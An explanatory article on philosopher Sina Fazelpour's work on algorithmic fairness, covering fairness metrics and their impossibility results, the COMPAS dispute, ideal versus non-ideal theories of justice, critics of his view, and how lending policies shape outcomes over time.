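# Sina Fazelpour on algorithmic fairness, diversity and value alignment

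## Fazelpour's career, fairness metrics and two approaches to justice

Sina Fazelpour is a philosopher and computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston. He studies how to judge decisions that people make with the help of algorithms, and how diverse groups can reason well together. On his homepage, he traces both lines of work to the question of how diverse societies that depend on technology should organise and evaluate how they produce knowledge. He put the question more plainly in Northeastern's *Faculty Spotlight*, asking how communities make "good" decisions and adding that "good" has to cover fairness and inclusion as well as accuracy.

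Fazelpour came to philosophy from engineering. His biography for the podcast On Wisdom lists a bachelor's degree in electrical and biomedical engineering from McMaster University, a master's in medical biophysics from the University of Toronto and a doctorate in philosophy from the University of British Columbia. From 2019 to 2021 he held a Canadian postdoctoral fellowship at Carnegie Mellon University for a project called "Varieties of Algorithmic Unfairness". He worked there with the philosopher David Danks and the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who became his co-authors on much of his work on fairness.

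Fazelpour joined Northeastern University in 2021, and in June 2026 the university still listed him as an assistant professor of philosophy and computer science. In 2022 the philanthropic venture Schmidt Futures chose him for its first group of AI2050 Early Career Fellows. His fellowship project, according to Schmidt Sciences, is a framework for building practical and ethical values into teams of human experts and AI tools. From 2022 to 2025 he was also a visiting AI fellow at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, where he helped create its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

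### From a prediction to a decision

A lender that uses a predictive model starts with records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and repayment. A learning algorithm searches those records for patterns associated with repayment. The resulting model scores new applicants, and the lender approves everyone above a chosen threshold. In parole decisions, a similar model estimates the chance that a prisoner will commit another crime, and an official may or may not follow the score. Such scores can be accurate for a group without showing what any one person will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that if 7 out of 10 prisoners with a certain score reoffend, a 70% risk was the correct figure for all ten, including the three who did not.

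Deleting race or sex from the records rarely works as a safeguard, because other details carry the same information. In the United States, for example, a postal code is often a fairly good predictor of race. Researchers therefore turned to fairness metrics, which are formulas that measure how differently a model treats two groups of people, or how much its errors about them differ. These are usually protected groups, defined by a trait such as race or sex on which the law restricts discrimination.

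Three conditions come up often. In the notation below, G is a person's group, Y = 1 means the good outcome happens (the borrower repays), and Ŷ = 1 means the model predicts that outcome and the lender approves the loan.

- Demographic parity: each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).
- Equalized odds: the true positive rate (the share of repayers whom the lender approves) is the same for each group, and so is the false positive rate (the share of defaulters whom the lender approves). P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0.
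- Predictive parity: a favourable prediction is right equally often for each group. P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b).

Demographic parity is the closest of these to a familiar legal test. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) presents it as a stricter form of the US "four-fifths rule", under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), where they raised two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by approving reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. It also rules out even a perfect model if the groups repay at different rates. Equalized odds always permits a perfect model, and it gives a lender a reason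 to improve its predictions for every group instead of just the largest.

### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay it. The model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would default | 50 | 80 |
| Repayers approved | 40 | 16 |
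| Defaulters approved | 10 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of approvals that are right | 80% | 50% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, but the other two conditions fail by a wide margin. Approvals are correct 80% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B, and group B's selection rate is 64% of group A's, below the four-fifths threshold.

Fixing one failure makes another worse. To make 80% of group B's approvals correct while still approving 16 of its repayers, the lender could approve only 4 defaulters instead of 16. Group B's false positive rate would then fall to 0.05, which violates equalized odds, and its selection rate would drop from 32% to 20%. To reach demographic parity by raising group B's selection rate, the lender would have to approve 50 people in the group, of whom at most 20 would repay.

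Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this is no accident of the numbers. Write p for a group's base rate (the share of its members for whom the outcome is positive), PPV for the share of positive predictions that are right, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Out of N people, the model correctly picks out TPR × pN. For every correct positive prediction there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ones by the (1 − p)N people whose outcome is negative gives

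FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the model never makes a wrong positive prediction. Neither equal base rates nor a model without false positives is common in lending or criminal justice. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) reached a parallel result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score means the same probability in every group, then in general the groups' average scores cannot match both among people who turn out positive and among those who turn out negative.

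Both proofs grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct for both groups. (Here the "positive" prediction is the unfavourable one, which does not change the algebra.) Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a tool with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates. Some critics had called ProPublica's cut-off for "high risk" too low, but the imbalance persisted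 at the higher cut-off they preferred.

The theorem does not settle which condition a court or a bank should give up, and philosophers still disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a dispute between Brian Hedden and Lily Hu. Hedden holds that the only statistical condition fairness requires is that a score carry the same evidential weight in each group. Hu replied in 2025 that an imperfect score cannot do this for all the groups a person belongs to. Others look at whether the people who use a model care equally about mistakes in each group. Chouldechova cautions that fairness is a social and ethical idea, not a statistical one. Hardt and colleagues concede that their own metric uses only the statistics of groups, predictions and outcomes, which can be identical in two situations with quite different causes.

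### Where bias enters, and what would remove it

*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks 2021), a survey for philosophers, is mainly concerned with the causes of bias. Fazelpour and Danks use "bias" neutrally to mean a systematic deviation from some standard, so the kind of bias depends on the standard. A model is statistically biased if its predictions depart systematically from the data on past cases. It is morally biased if they depart from a moral norm, for instance because a student's gender affects the prediction in a way that it should not. Social and legal norms provide other standards. A model can easily meet one standard and violate another, since a model that accurately reflects an unjust past is statistically unbiased but may be morally biased. Fazelpour and Danks explain the stalemate over COMPAS in this way. Its defenders usually had statistical bias in mind and its opponents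 moral bias, so both descriptions could be true.

Their running example is a university that predicts which students will succeed. Bias can enter before the university collects any data, when it decides what "success" means. If success means first-year grades, and minority students face extra obstacles in their first year, an admissions office using the prediction will turn away applicants who would have ranked higher on second-year grades. The same prediction could help those students if the university used it to decide who gets tutoring, so whether an algorithm does harm depends partly on how it is used.

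The data are a second point of entry. A university that measures students' needs with a survey given at the counselling service will know little about students who never go there, and its model will probably serve them worse. Modelling and validation are a third, because developers choose which errors to minimise. A model with good overall accuracy may still wrongly mark many struggling students as needing no help. Deployment is the last. If support goes only to students below a certain grade average, some have a reason to let their grades slip.

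These cases need different fixes. A better survey would help with the missing students but not with the perverse incentive, which comes from the rule for handing out support. The usual strategy in fair machine learning is to pick a metric and adjust the data or the algorithm until the measured disparity shrinks. Fazelpour and Danks observe that this counters a moral bias by adding a statistical one, without diagnosing the source of the moral bias. They think that when students fail because the university treats them unjustly, the proper response is often to change the university.

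They do not see this as a case against algorithms, because even a biased model may do better than the officials it replaces, and the impossibility results also hold for structured decisions by humans. The survey does not estimate how much each source of bias contributes in practice. Its student example is an illustration, not a study of a real university, so someone deciding where to spend a limited budget would need evidence from the institution itself.

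### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Political philosophers have long asked whether to start from a picture of fairness or from the causes of unfairness. The modern terms, ideal and non-ideal theory, come from John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* dominated the field for decades. An ideal theorist, in the sense relevant here, first describes a perfectly just state and then judges the actual world by its distance from it. As Valentini explains in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012), Rawls worked out his principles by assuming that everyone does what justice requires of them (full compliance) and that society is developed enough to make justice achievable. Non-ideal theory drops one or both assumptions. In the version that Fazelpour takes up, the theorist starts from actual injustices and asks what causes them, what would reduce them and who is responsible.

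Rawls knew that people break the rules, but he thought ideal theory was the only systematic way to understand the more urgent problems of an unjust world. His view has some merit. Calling a practice unjust means comparing it with some idea of what justice would require, so an ideal provides a standard for judging practices. It also gives reformers a goal, without which they could make a series of small improvements that lead nowhere good.

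A yardstick that assumes full compliance gives little guidance on what to do when other people shirk. Valentini imagines a rich woman who gives away exactly the share of her wealth that would end poverty if everyone else gave theirs, but nobody else does. If she could help many more people at little cost to herself, it seems that she ought to give more. But a man who would be alone in protesting against an unjust imprisonment, with no chance of changing the outcome, may have no duty to protest at all. The full-compliance principle, that each person should do their share, gives the wrong answer in the first case and a doubtful one in the second.

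*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) draws on broader objections raised by Amartya Sen, Charles Mills and Elizabeth Anderson. Sen argues that a theory of justice should help remove the injustices people actually complain of. A description of a perfectly just society is not enough for that, because the world may fall short of it in several ways at once and the description does not rank them. Mills worries that an ideal can hide injustice. The picture of a just society determines what people recognize as unjust and how they describe it, so a picture that leaves out the history of racial oppression will make the effects of that oppression hard to see.

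Anderson shows how this can go wrong in policy. If a just society would ignore race, then affirmative action looks like a defect and abolishing it looks like progress. But if people are worse off because others have long treated them differently because of their race, a race-blind rule may leave that disadvantage in place. Anderson would first find out what causes the disadvantage, and then ask who can change it.

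Defenders of ideal theory can reasonably answer that her example counts against copying one feature of a just society into an unjust one, which Rawls's method does not require. Anderson also uses ideals, but she treats them as hypotheses about what would solve a problem, to be revised if they fail in practice. The two sides still disagree about whether the ideal has to come first and whether evidence about its effects can count against it.

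In the loan example, the lender controls its own predictions, but not the schooling, wages and past lending that left the two groups with different repayment rates. Fazelpour and Lipton regard fairness metrics as small-scale ideals. They conclude from the impossibility results that no single decision-maker can end every disparity at once through its own choices. If the ideal consists of several equalities and only some are within reach, the lender needs a reason beyond the ideal itself for choosing among them.

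## The argument against treating fairness metrics as ideals

Fazelpour and Lipton presented their argument at a conference on AI and ethics in New York in February 2020. By then, researchers had proposed many fairness metrics but could not agree on which to use. Fazelpour and Lipton blamed the method that produced the metrics. Their argument has three premises.

1. Researchers in fair machine learning describe a fair state, measure how far a model falls short of it and adjust the model to shrink the gap. This is ideal theory on the scale of a single decision-maker.
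2. Ideal theory, applied in this simple way, overlooks or distorts some injustices, can recommend bad remedies and does not say who should act.
3. Fair machine learning has the same faults.

They conclude that a decision-maker who wants to act justly has to know what caused a disparity and what a remedy would do, and that a fairness metric doesn't show either.

### From an ideal to an adjusted model

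Researchers usually begin with a general idea of fairness, for example that similar people should get similar treatment, that group membership should make no difference, or that a difference is acceptable only if the purpose of the decision justifies it. Fazelpour and Lipton trace these ideas to court cases and people's intuitions and, less often, to philosophers such as Rawls.

Turning the idea into a formula takes further value judgements. "Religion should make no difference to a loan decision" could mean that approval rates are the same for every religion, or that an applicant's religion has no causal effect on the decision. Suppose a lender approves fewer loans in one region, for reasons unrelated to religion, and most members of a minority religion live there. The lender fails the first test but passes the second. Once developers have chosen a formula, they only consider remedies that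 change the data, the algorithm or the approval thresholds.

In *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, Otto Sahlgren of Tampere University says he thinks this description fits only part of the field. Sahlgren objects to the conference paper's claim that the purpose of fairness tools is to make allocations just in an unjust world. Some researchers only want to explain what fairness in prediction is. Others idealise to keep complications under control while they work out a principle, as physicists do when they study frictionless surfaces. Fazelpour and Lipton could grant all of this, because their complaint applies once somebody uses the metric to pick a model for real applicants, when the aim is practical.

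In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher accepts that researchers often treat metrics as definitions of fairness, but argues that this is a mistake. Auditors who use a metric assume that a fair model must satisfy it, while developers who build it into training assume that a model satisfying it is fair. He gives counterexamples to both assumptions for calibration by group, which requires a given score to mean the same thing for every group.

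- A city treats every house for lead paint, because poisoning a child is far worse than paying for needless work. Every house gets the top score, though Black owners' homes contain lead more often. This violates calibration, but nobody has been treated unfairly.
- A bank scores applicants by postal code alone, in order to turn away Black applicants. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated.

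Fleisher concludes that metrics provide evidence of fairness or unfairness, which further facts can outweigh or explain away. A gap in false positive rates is a reason to investigate, but closing the gap may not help anyone. A developer could equalise the false positive rates of COMPAS by giving white defendants higher risk scores, and Black defendants would be no better off. Fleisher calls this "news management" because it changes the evidence without reducing the injustice.

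Fleisher's theory is more a friendly amendment to Fazelpour and Lipton's argument than a rebuttal. They also say that many metrics are useful for flagging disparities that need a closer look. Fleisher regards such remarks as passing concessions and develops the idea into a theory, but it doesn't undermine their case against optimising a metric.

### Whether one needs an ideal to recognise injustice

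The second premise has the same faults that Sen, Mills and Anderson found in ideal theory. The usual objection to their criticism is that nobody could recognise an injustice without an ideal to compare it with. Fazelpour and Lipton reply that, like Anderson, they keep ideals as revisable hypotheses, and that the test of an ideal is whether acting on it deals with people's reasonable complaints.

This only moves the difficulty, since someone still has to decide which complaints are reasonable. Sahlgren has a better answer. He agrees that even non-ideal theory needs some conception of justice or injustice, but thinks the conception can be incomplete. A lender can rank two models by how unfair they are without knowing what a perfectly fair one would be. On this view, everyone needs a standard, and the dispute is about whether it has to fully describe a fair state.

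In *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, Rush Stewart (2024) defends a different use for ideals. He asks what a metric would require if it held for every possible way of dividing a population into groups. Strict calibration (70% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome, and so on for every score) would then require perfect predictions. Equalized odds would require only that people with the same outcome get the same score, so a model that gave everyone the same score would count as perfectly fair. Stewart considers Sen's objection that an ideal does not help people choose among imperfect options. He replies that his ideals come from the same metrics people apply in imperfect cases, but admits that this does not fully answer the objection. His method does show what equalized odds leaves out. But a lender who cannot predict perfectly still has to choose between equalized odds and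 calibration, and knowing which has the better ideal may not settle that choice.

### Four cases

The third premise rests on examples, such as a judge who denies parole to everybody, whatever the facts of the case. The rate of favourable decisions is zero in every group, so demographic parity holds. The true and false positive rates are also zero, so equalized odds holds too. Predictive parity does not apply, because there are no favourable decisions to check. The judge still wrongs the prisoners by ignoring their cases, however anyone else fares. Fazelpour and Lipton draw on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between injustices that depend on a comparison with other people and those that do not. Nearly all fairness metrics are comparative. They also compare only specified groups, so an employer who marks people down for their height or weight may still satisfy them.

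A defender of metrics could say that developers maximise accuracy subject to a fairness condition, and a model as crude as this judge would be too inaccurate to use. That is probably true, but it treats a prisoner's complaint as a loss of average performance, which an institution may trade for something else. Institutions are not supposed to trade away a person's right to have their case considered.

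The next case is American higher education, where white students are underrepresented relative to East Asian students, and Black students are underrepresented relative to white students. Both gaps violate demographic parity, but the first exists despite a history of discrimination against Asian Americans, while the second stems from a history of discrimination against Black Americans. A metric that gives the same result whichever group is ahead does not distinguish between these gaps. This symmetry is a virtue when measuring income inequality, since it should not matter who the rich people are, but in admissions it removes information that the university needs. The university could apply the metric only to the second gap, but it would be relying on history to make that decision.

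The strongest case comes from a 2018 study by Lipton, Chouldechova and Julian McAuley of admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. They examined algorithms designed both to be blind to gender and to satisfy demographic parity. Because such a model cannot use gender directly, it reaches parity by weighting details that correlate with gender, such as an applicant's subfield. In an invented example, a department first admits 20% of applicants in human-computer interaction and 60% in machine learning, regardless of gender. It then moves both rates to 40%, which brings men and women to parity.

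| | Applicants | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, human-computer interaction | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Men, human-computer interaction | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Women, machine learning | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Men, machine learning | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| All women | 40 | 12 (30%) | 16 (40%) |
| All men | 60 | 28 (47%) | 24 (40%) |

The department admits more women overall but fewer in machine learning, where they were already scarce. Men in human-computer interaction gain places. In the real data, too, the adjustment favoured subfields that more women had historically chosen and penalised women in the others. Fazelpour and Lipton also make the plausible prediction that such a policy could steer future applicants towards fields where women are already well represented.

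The study is strongest as evidence against combining blindness with parity. A department that took gender into account could admit the same 16 women and 24 men without turning away more women in machine learning. So someone who cares about demographic parity could accept the study's result and give up blindness. They would then need a reason to prefer parity to blindness, which is roughly what Fazelpour and Lipton say is missing.

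The last case is an employer who hires fewer people from one group because of disparities that began in education. A table of right and wrong predictions does not show whether the schools, the employer or both discriminated. Some causal metrics trace how race affects a decision through schooling, but they do not determine how much of that effect this employer ought to put right. Fazelpour and Lipton show that the question of responsibility is open, but they do not offer a theory that would answer it.

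Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, give a more definite answer for engineers. They hold that a model can be unjust regardless of the decisions people base on it. Roughly, a model is just only if its developers could not make it work better for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Their example of a model that fails this test is exam-monitoring software that works worse on darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the default.

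Lazar and Stone reject the "maximalist" view that people should forget abstract criteria and build just societies. An engineer who shapes predictions to bring about a just society may bypass the democratic process. This is also circular because officials want to justify a decision with the prediction, but they cannot if the developer chose the prediction to produce that decision.

Fazelpour and Lipton are not quite maximalists, because they ask people to evaluate a model's social effects but do not ask engineers to remake society through it. They could also welcome the principle, since it depends on facts they say fairness metrics leave out: which groups are disadvantaged and why the model serves them badly. The remaining dispute is over how far anyone can judge a model separately from its use.

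### What the impossibility results mean

Fazelpour and Lipton call the proofs that fairness metrics conflict a "frank confirmation" that the world is not ideal and that one lender's predictions cannot make it ideal, while some readers take the proofs to show that fairness is impossible. Fazelpour and Lipton also think the proofs are useful to philosophy because they give precise cases of the problem Sen raised, in which moving closer to the ideal in one respect means moving away from it in another.

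But the claim about the world is too strong. The proofs require only that base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, and neither has to result from injustice. Metrics can fail even when base rates are equal. Fleisher retells Brian Hedden's example, in which people receive coins at random, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and are then randomly assigned to two rooms. An assessor predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 have coins with a 0.6 chance and 10 have coins with a 0.4 chance.

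If the coins land as expected, 10 out of 20 come up heads in each room. The assessor wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 people in room A whose coins land tails, and for 4 of the 10 in room B. Its predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. The assessor therefore violates both equalized odds and predictive parity, even though nobody has done anything unjust.

Fazelpour and Lipton's practical conclusion still holds, because it requires only that the decision-maker cannot satisfy every metric by changing the predictions. The example even supports it, since this is another disparity that means little until someone finds out where it came from. Lazar and Stone similarly see no injustice in the original game, but think it would start to look unfair if people played repeatedly for real benefits and one group was already disadvantaged.

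### Certificates of fairness and the alternative

Fazelpour and Lipton also worry that a company can go on using machine learning as before, pick a metric that its model satisfies and treat the result as a certificate of fairness. They cite the hiring company Pymetrics, which relied on demographic parity alone to describe its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". The example shows that the company claimed more than its test could support, but not that the system discriminated against anyone. Fazelpour and Lipton put some of the blame on researchers for calling their metrics definitions of fairness and their algorithms fair by definition.

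Fazelpour and Lipton would instead begin with research into the causes of a particular injustice. This takes knowledge of the field and involves value judgements of its own. Even "race" is not a fixed input, because unemployment, imprisonment and poverty affect how people classify others and themselves. The decision-maker should then treat the use of a model as an intervention in society and study its effects on the whole system of people around it, including effects that appear only over time. They admit that it is unclear when a given decision-maker should intervene, and think that human judgement will have to settle this for the foreseeable future.

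That is more a research agenda than a method. Sahlgren makes it more concrete by distinguishing six non-ideal approaches, which might look like this for a lender:

| Approach | What the lender would do |
|---|---|
| Negative | Find particular wrongs in its lending and reduce them, without first defining a fair model |
| Comparative | Rank the models it could actually use and choose the least unfair |
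| Transitional | Keep a fairness metric as a long-term goal and look for acceptable steps towards it |
| Attention to the past | Find out how earlier injustice shaped applicants' records, and try to repair the effects |
| Attention to use | Check how loan officers and borrowers respond to the predictions |
| Partial compliance | Plan for other lenders, or its own staff, who do not act fairly |

The lender could combine several of these. Sahlgren sees ideal and non-ideal approaches as two ends of a continuum and thinks the field needs both. A lender that always picks the best available model may make a series of compromises that do not add up to progress. The transitional approach gives fairness metrics a role that Fazelpour and Lipton hardly discuss, as goals that are out of reach now but may become achievable.

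### Critics who go further

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that relying on an algorithmic system under background structural injustice is procedurally unjust, because the system on its own has too crude a model of which cases are relevantly similar. For example, two loan applicants may have missed the same number of payments for very different reasons. This objection would apply even to a model that satisfied every metric. How much it counts against using algorithms depends partly on the alternative. Human officials can also lump unlike cases together, and as Fazelpour and Danks pointed out, even a biased model may do better than the officials it replaces.

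Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the debate about whether algorithms can be fair "misses the mark". In his view, their statistical properties are at best vaguely related to what happens to people, so critics should examine the organisations and politics around the algorithms. Fazelpour and Lipton would agree that critics should look there, but they still see metrics as useful warning signs. If Narayanan is right about how loose the connection is, metrics will often raise false alarms or miss real problems. How reliable the metrics are probably varies from one use to another, as Fleisher's account would predict.

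### Accuracy, fairness and the law

*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) extends the earlier argument to the common assumption that a fairer model must be less accurate, and that someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. It also applies the argument to a similar supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability (how well people can understand a model).

Let H be all the models a developer could choose, and L(h) the measured error of a model h. Let H_A be the models whose error is within some small margin ε of the lowest possible, and H_C the models that satisfy a fairness condition. Because H_C is part of H, the best model in it cannot have a lower error than the best model overall:

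min L(h) over H_C ≥ min L(h) over H.

But a fair model need not be less accurate, and the loss of accuracy is notable only if H_A and H_C have no model in common. Models with nearly the same accuracy can treat groups very differently, so a developer should check whether the two sets overlap rather than assume they don't.

Even if they do not overlap, the lost accuracy may not matter. Fazelpour gives the example of a health-care algorithm that used spending on patients to measure how much care they needed. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so a model could predict it very accurately and still be wrong about who was ill. A better measure of need would make the model both fairer and more accurate at identifying who needs care.

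A less accurate model can also lead to better decisions when people use it as an aid. Suppose a doctor misreads 20 scans out of 100. Model A misreads 10, all among the doctor's 20. Model B misreads 15, all of which the doctor reads correctly. The doctor, the model or both are right on 90 scans with model A and on all 100 with model B. Model B is the more useful aid, provided the doctor can tell when to trust it. Interpretability may therefore be worth some loss of accuracy if it helps the doctor see when the model is likely to be wrong. Similarly, an update that improves a model on average can make the doctor's decisions worse if it introduces mistakes in cases where the doctor had learned to rely on the model.

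Fazelpour therefore calls it a category mistake to judge a model apart from the people who use it, since the model is only one part of how an institution makes decisions. This is an answer to the kind of separation that Lazar and Stone defend, though he does not direct it at them. They could reply that software that fails on dark skin is defective no matter who uses it. Both points seem right, and the second is easiest to accept when the model's failure is avoidable and no user could compensate for it.

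The argument matters in American discrimination law. An employer whose hiring policy disproportionately harms a protected group can defend the policy as a "business necessity" if it serves a legitimate aim that the employer could not adequately achieve by other means. In 2018 Kleinberg and co-authors argued that algorithms could make such cases clearer, because they "precisely quantify trade-offs among society's different goals". They added that auditors must be able to examine the choices behind a model, such as the outcome it predicts and the data it uses. Fazelpour thinks an auditor would also need to know how staff use the predictions, and whether the model makes up for their weaknesses or repeats them.

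He accepts that real conflicts between values will remain, and his examples show that a sacrifice in the model can serve both values, but not how often it does. Still, they suggest that an employer who claims it had no alternative needs more evidence than a graph of accuracy against fairness. A policy that was necessary when the employer adopted it may also stop being necessary once the model or the applicants change.

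## Judging policies over time, and what simulations show

People and institutions react to the decisions a model informs. A borrower who defaults finds the next loan harder to get, and students may move to subjects where they expect a better chance of admission. In *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* (2022), Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks therefore argue that moral judgement should apply to the whole trajectory, which is the course a social system takes after an intervention, including later decisions and reactions. They think a trajectory can be better or worse than the sum of its moments, and that a sound procedure does not guarantee a good trajectory.

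Fairness metrics miss this because they describe a snapshot of past data and cover only one decision-maker at a time. The snapshot can also make conflicts between metrics look more permanent than they are. Chouldechova's proof takes each group's base rate as given, but a policy may change the base rates. Fazelpour and colleagues cite a labour market model by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen in which a temporary policy that takes group membership into account leads to a lasting state that group-blind policies can maintain.

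### How a fair rule can harm the group it protects

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank whose loans change its customers' credit scores. Let ρ be the probability that a borrower repays. In their simulations a score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, so the expected change is

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150.

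A loan helps borrowers on average only if ρ, their probability of repayment, is above 2/3. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at ρ = 0.8. Without intervention, it lends only to people whose scores it can expect to rise. It could help more people by also lending to those with ρ between 2/3 and 0.8, but lending to people below 2/3 would hurt them on average.

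In an invented example, a bank lends to people from two groups. Group A has 900 people, 720 of whom have a 0.95 chance of repaying and the rest a 0.4 chance. Group B has 100 people: 20 with a 0.9 chance, 30 with a 0.7 chance and 50 with a 0.4 chance. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Demographic parity requires it to lend to the same share of each group, and because group A is much larger, the bank earns most by lending to 80% of both.

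| Share of group B that gets a loan | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in group B's credit scores | +10.5 | +12.75 | −5.25 |

Group B would gain from somewhat more lending, but parity leaves it worse off than no rule at all.

Liu and colleagues ran their model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equalising only the true positive rates did not lower it, and neither did maximising profit. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the three policies did harm. Liu and colleagues also proved that either fairness condition can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the groups' sizes and scores.

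The model shows that the same fairness metric can help or harm, and that the bank cannot predict which from its existing data. It does not show that parity is harmful in general. The gains and losses of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and people who are refused a loan keep the same score, so the model leaves out any harm the refusal does them. If the bank underestimates one group's ability to repay, it lends that group too little, and a fairness condition is more likely to help.

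Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank could instead maximise the protected group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example above, it would lend to half of group B if it could afford to. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) builds a similar idea into training, using a measure of how people fared after an earlier model's decisions. Both methods need good information about how decisions later affect people, which institutions often lack.

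### Elster's case for judging only the procedure

The political theorist Jon Elster argues that we should stop judging policies by their outcomes because we know too little about them. A lender may wait decades to learn whether a borrower repays in full, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Experts also disagree about which causal model of society is right. Elster warns that someone who already favours a policy can look for a model that supports it, then present the policy as the model's conclusion.

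He would judge the decision procedure instead. The more a procedure removes known obstacles to good decisions, such as prejudice or systematic errors of reasoning, the better it is. After that, people should "let the chips fall where they may". His view is an "impure" proceduralism because even a good procedure sometimes gives a result that somebody ought to overturn.

Fazelpour and colleagues agree that institutions should pay attention to every stage of a decision, but they reply that nobody can decide when to overturn a result without judging outcomes. They also argue that Elster's standard for procedures already depends on outcomes, since a mental shortcut counts as a bias only because it leads people away from what some theory of good choice recommends.

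The first reply is stronger, though it doesn't justify the old ambition of planning for every consequence. Fazelpour and colleagues concede that noticing a policy has gone badly wrong takes less knowledge than adjusting it in advance. The second reply doesn't cover every case, because some faults in a procedure are faults whatever the outcome. A bribed official, for example, corrupts a decision even if it turns out well. Fazelpour and colleagues can accept this, since they want people to judge trajectories as well as procedures.

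### Timing, robustness and the choice of model

One way to compare trajectories is by their timing. Some actions lead quickly to a good but imperfect state, while others lead slowly to a better one. Suppose one hiring plan immediately cuts the gap between two groups' hiring rates from 20 percentage points to 8 and leaves it there. Another leaves the gap at 20 for five years and then cuts it to 2. If we add up the yearly gaps, the two plans' totals are equal after 15 years, and the second plan's total is lower from then on. But the people who lose out in the first five years under the second plan are mostly not the people who benefit later, and the sum does not show whether they had a right to earlier improvement.

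Fazelpour and colleagues add that a policy can be worth trying for what people learn from it. Doctors run clinical trials even though some patients will get the worse treatment, because the results help them treat later patients better. Fazelpour and colleagues take this to show that the value of a trajectory is not a sum of momentary values. A decision theorist could answer that the sum already includes the value of knowledge, since it counts the later patients. So the clinical trial example shows that one must look far enough ahead. The argument about who bears the early burdens is a better reason to doubt that a trajectory's value is a sum.

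Trajectories also differ in robustness, or how well they hold up when conditions change. A policy that reliably gets close to a fair state may be preferable to one that reaches it only if everything goes to plan. For example, someone reforming an industry's hiring should expect only some employers to comply.

The right choice is harder to identify when the foreseeable disturbance is other people's wrongdoing. Fazelpour and colleagues imagine a job dealing with customers in a very racist society, where the better-qualified of two applicants belongs to an underrepresented minority. If the hiring algorithm doesn't account for the customers' racism, it leaves out something that will affect her work, her appraisals and her later career, as well as the data for the next version of the algorithm. But if it ranks her lower because of the racism, the employer gives in to it. The researchers leave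 the case open. The employer could also hire her and stop hostile customers from affecting her appraisals, but it would think of this only if it looked beyond the single hiring decision.

All these judgements depend on a model of society, and Fazelpour and colleagues deny that experts can build one without making value judgements. An employer that only wants to avoid doing further harm can use a fairly simple model. One that wants to compensate applicants for bad luck in their schooling or family background has to represent that history and what other institutions are doing about it. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore want people with different perspectives and aims to take part in the modelling. This is partly an answer to Elster, since it is harder to choose a model for its convenience when others are examining the choice.

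Fazelpour and colleagues decline to offer a general rule for how much speed to give up for a better result, or how much perfection to give up for robustness. They argue that any answer has to compare harms to different people, including people not yet born, and decide what each generation is entitled to, and that these answers vary with the context. That is a fair reason for not having a formula, but without one, an institution can pick whichever timescale makes its policy look good. Fazelpour and colleagues do recommend monitoring a policy as it unfolds, which would be a stronger safeguard if the institution had to say in advance when it expected results and what would count as failure.

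### When only some employers comply

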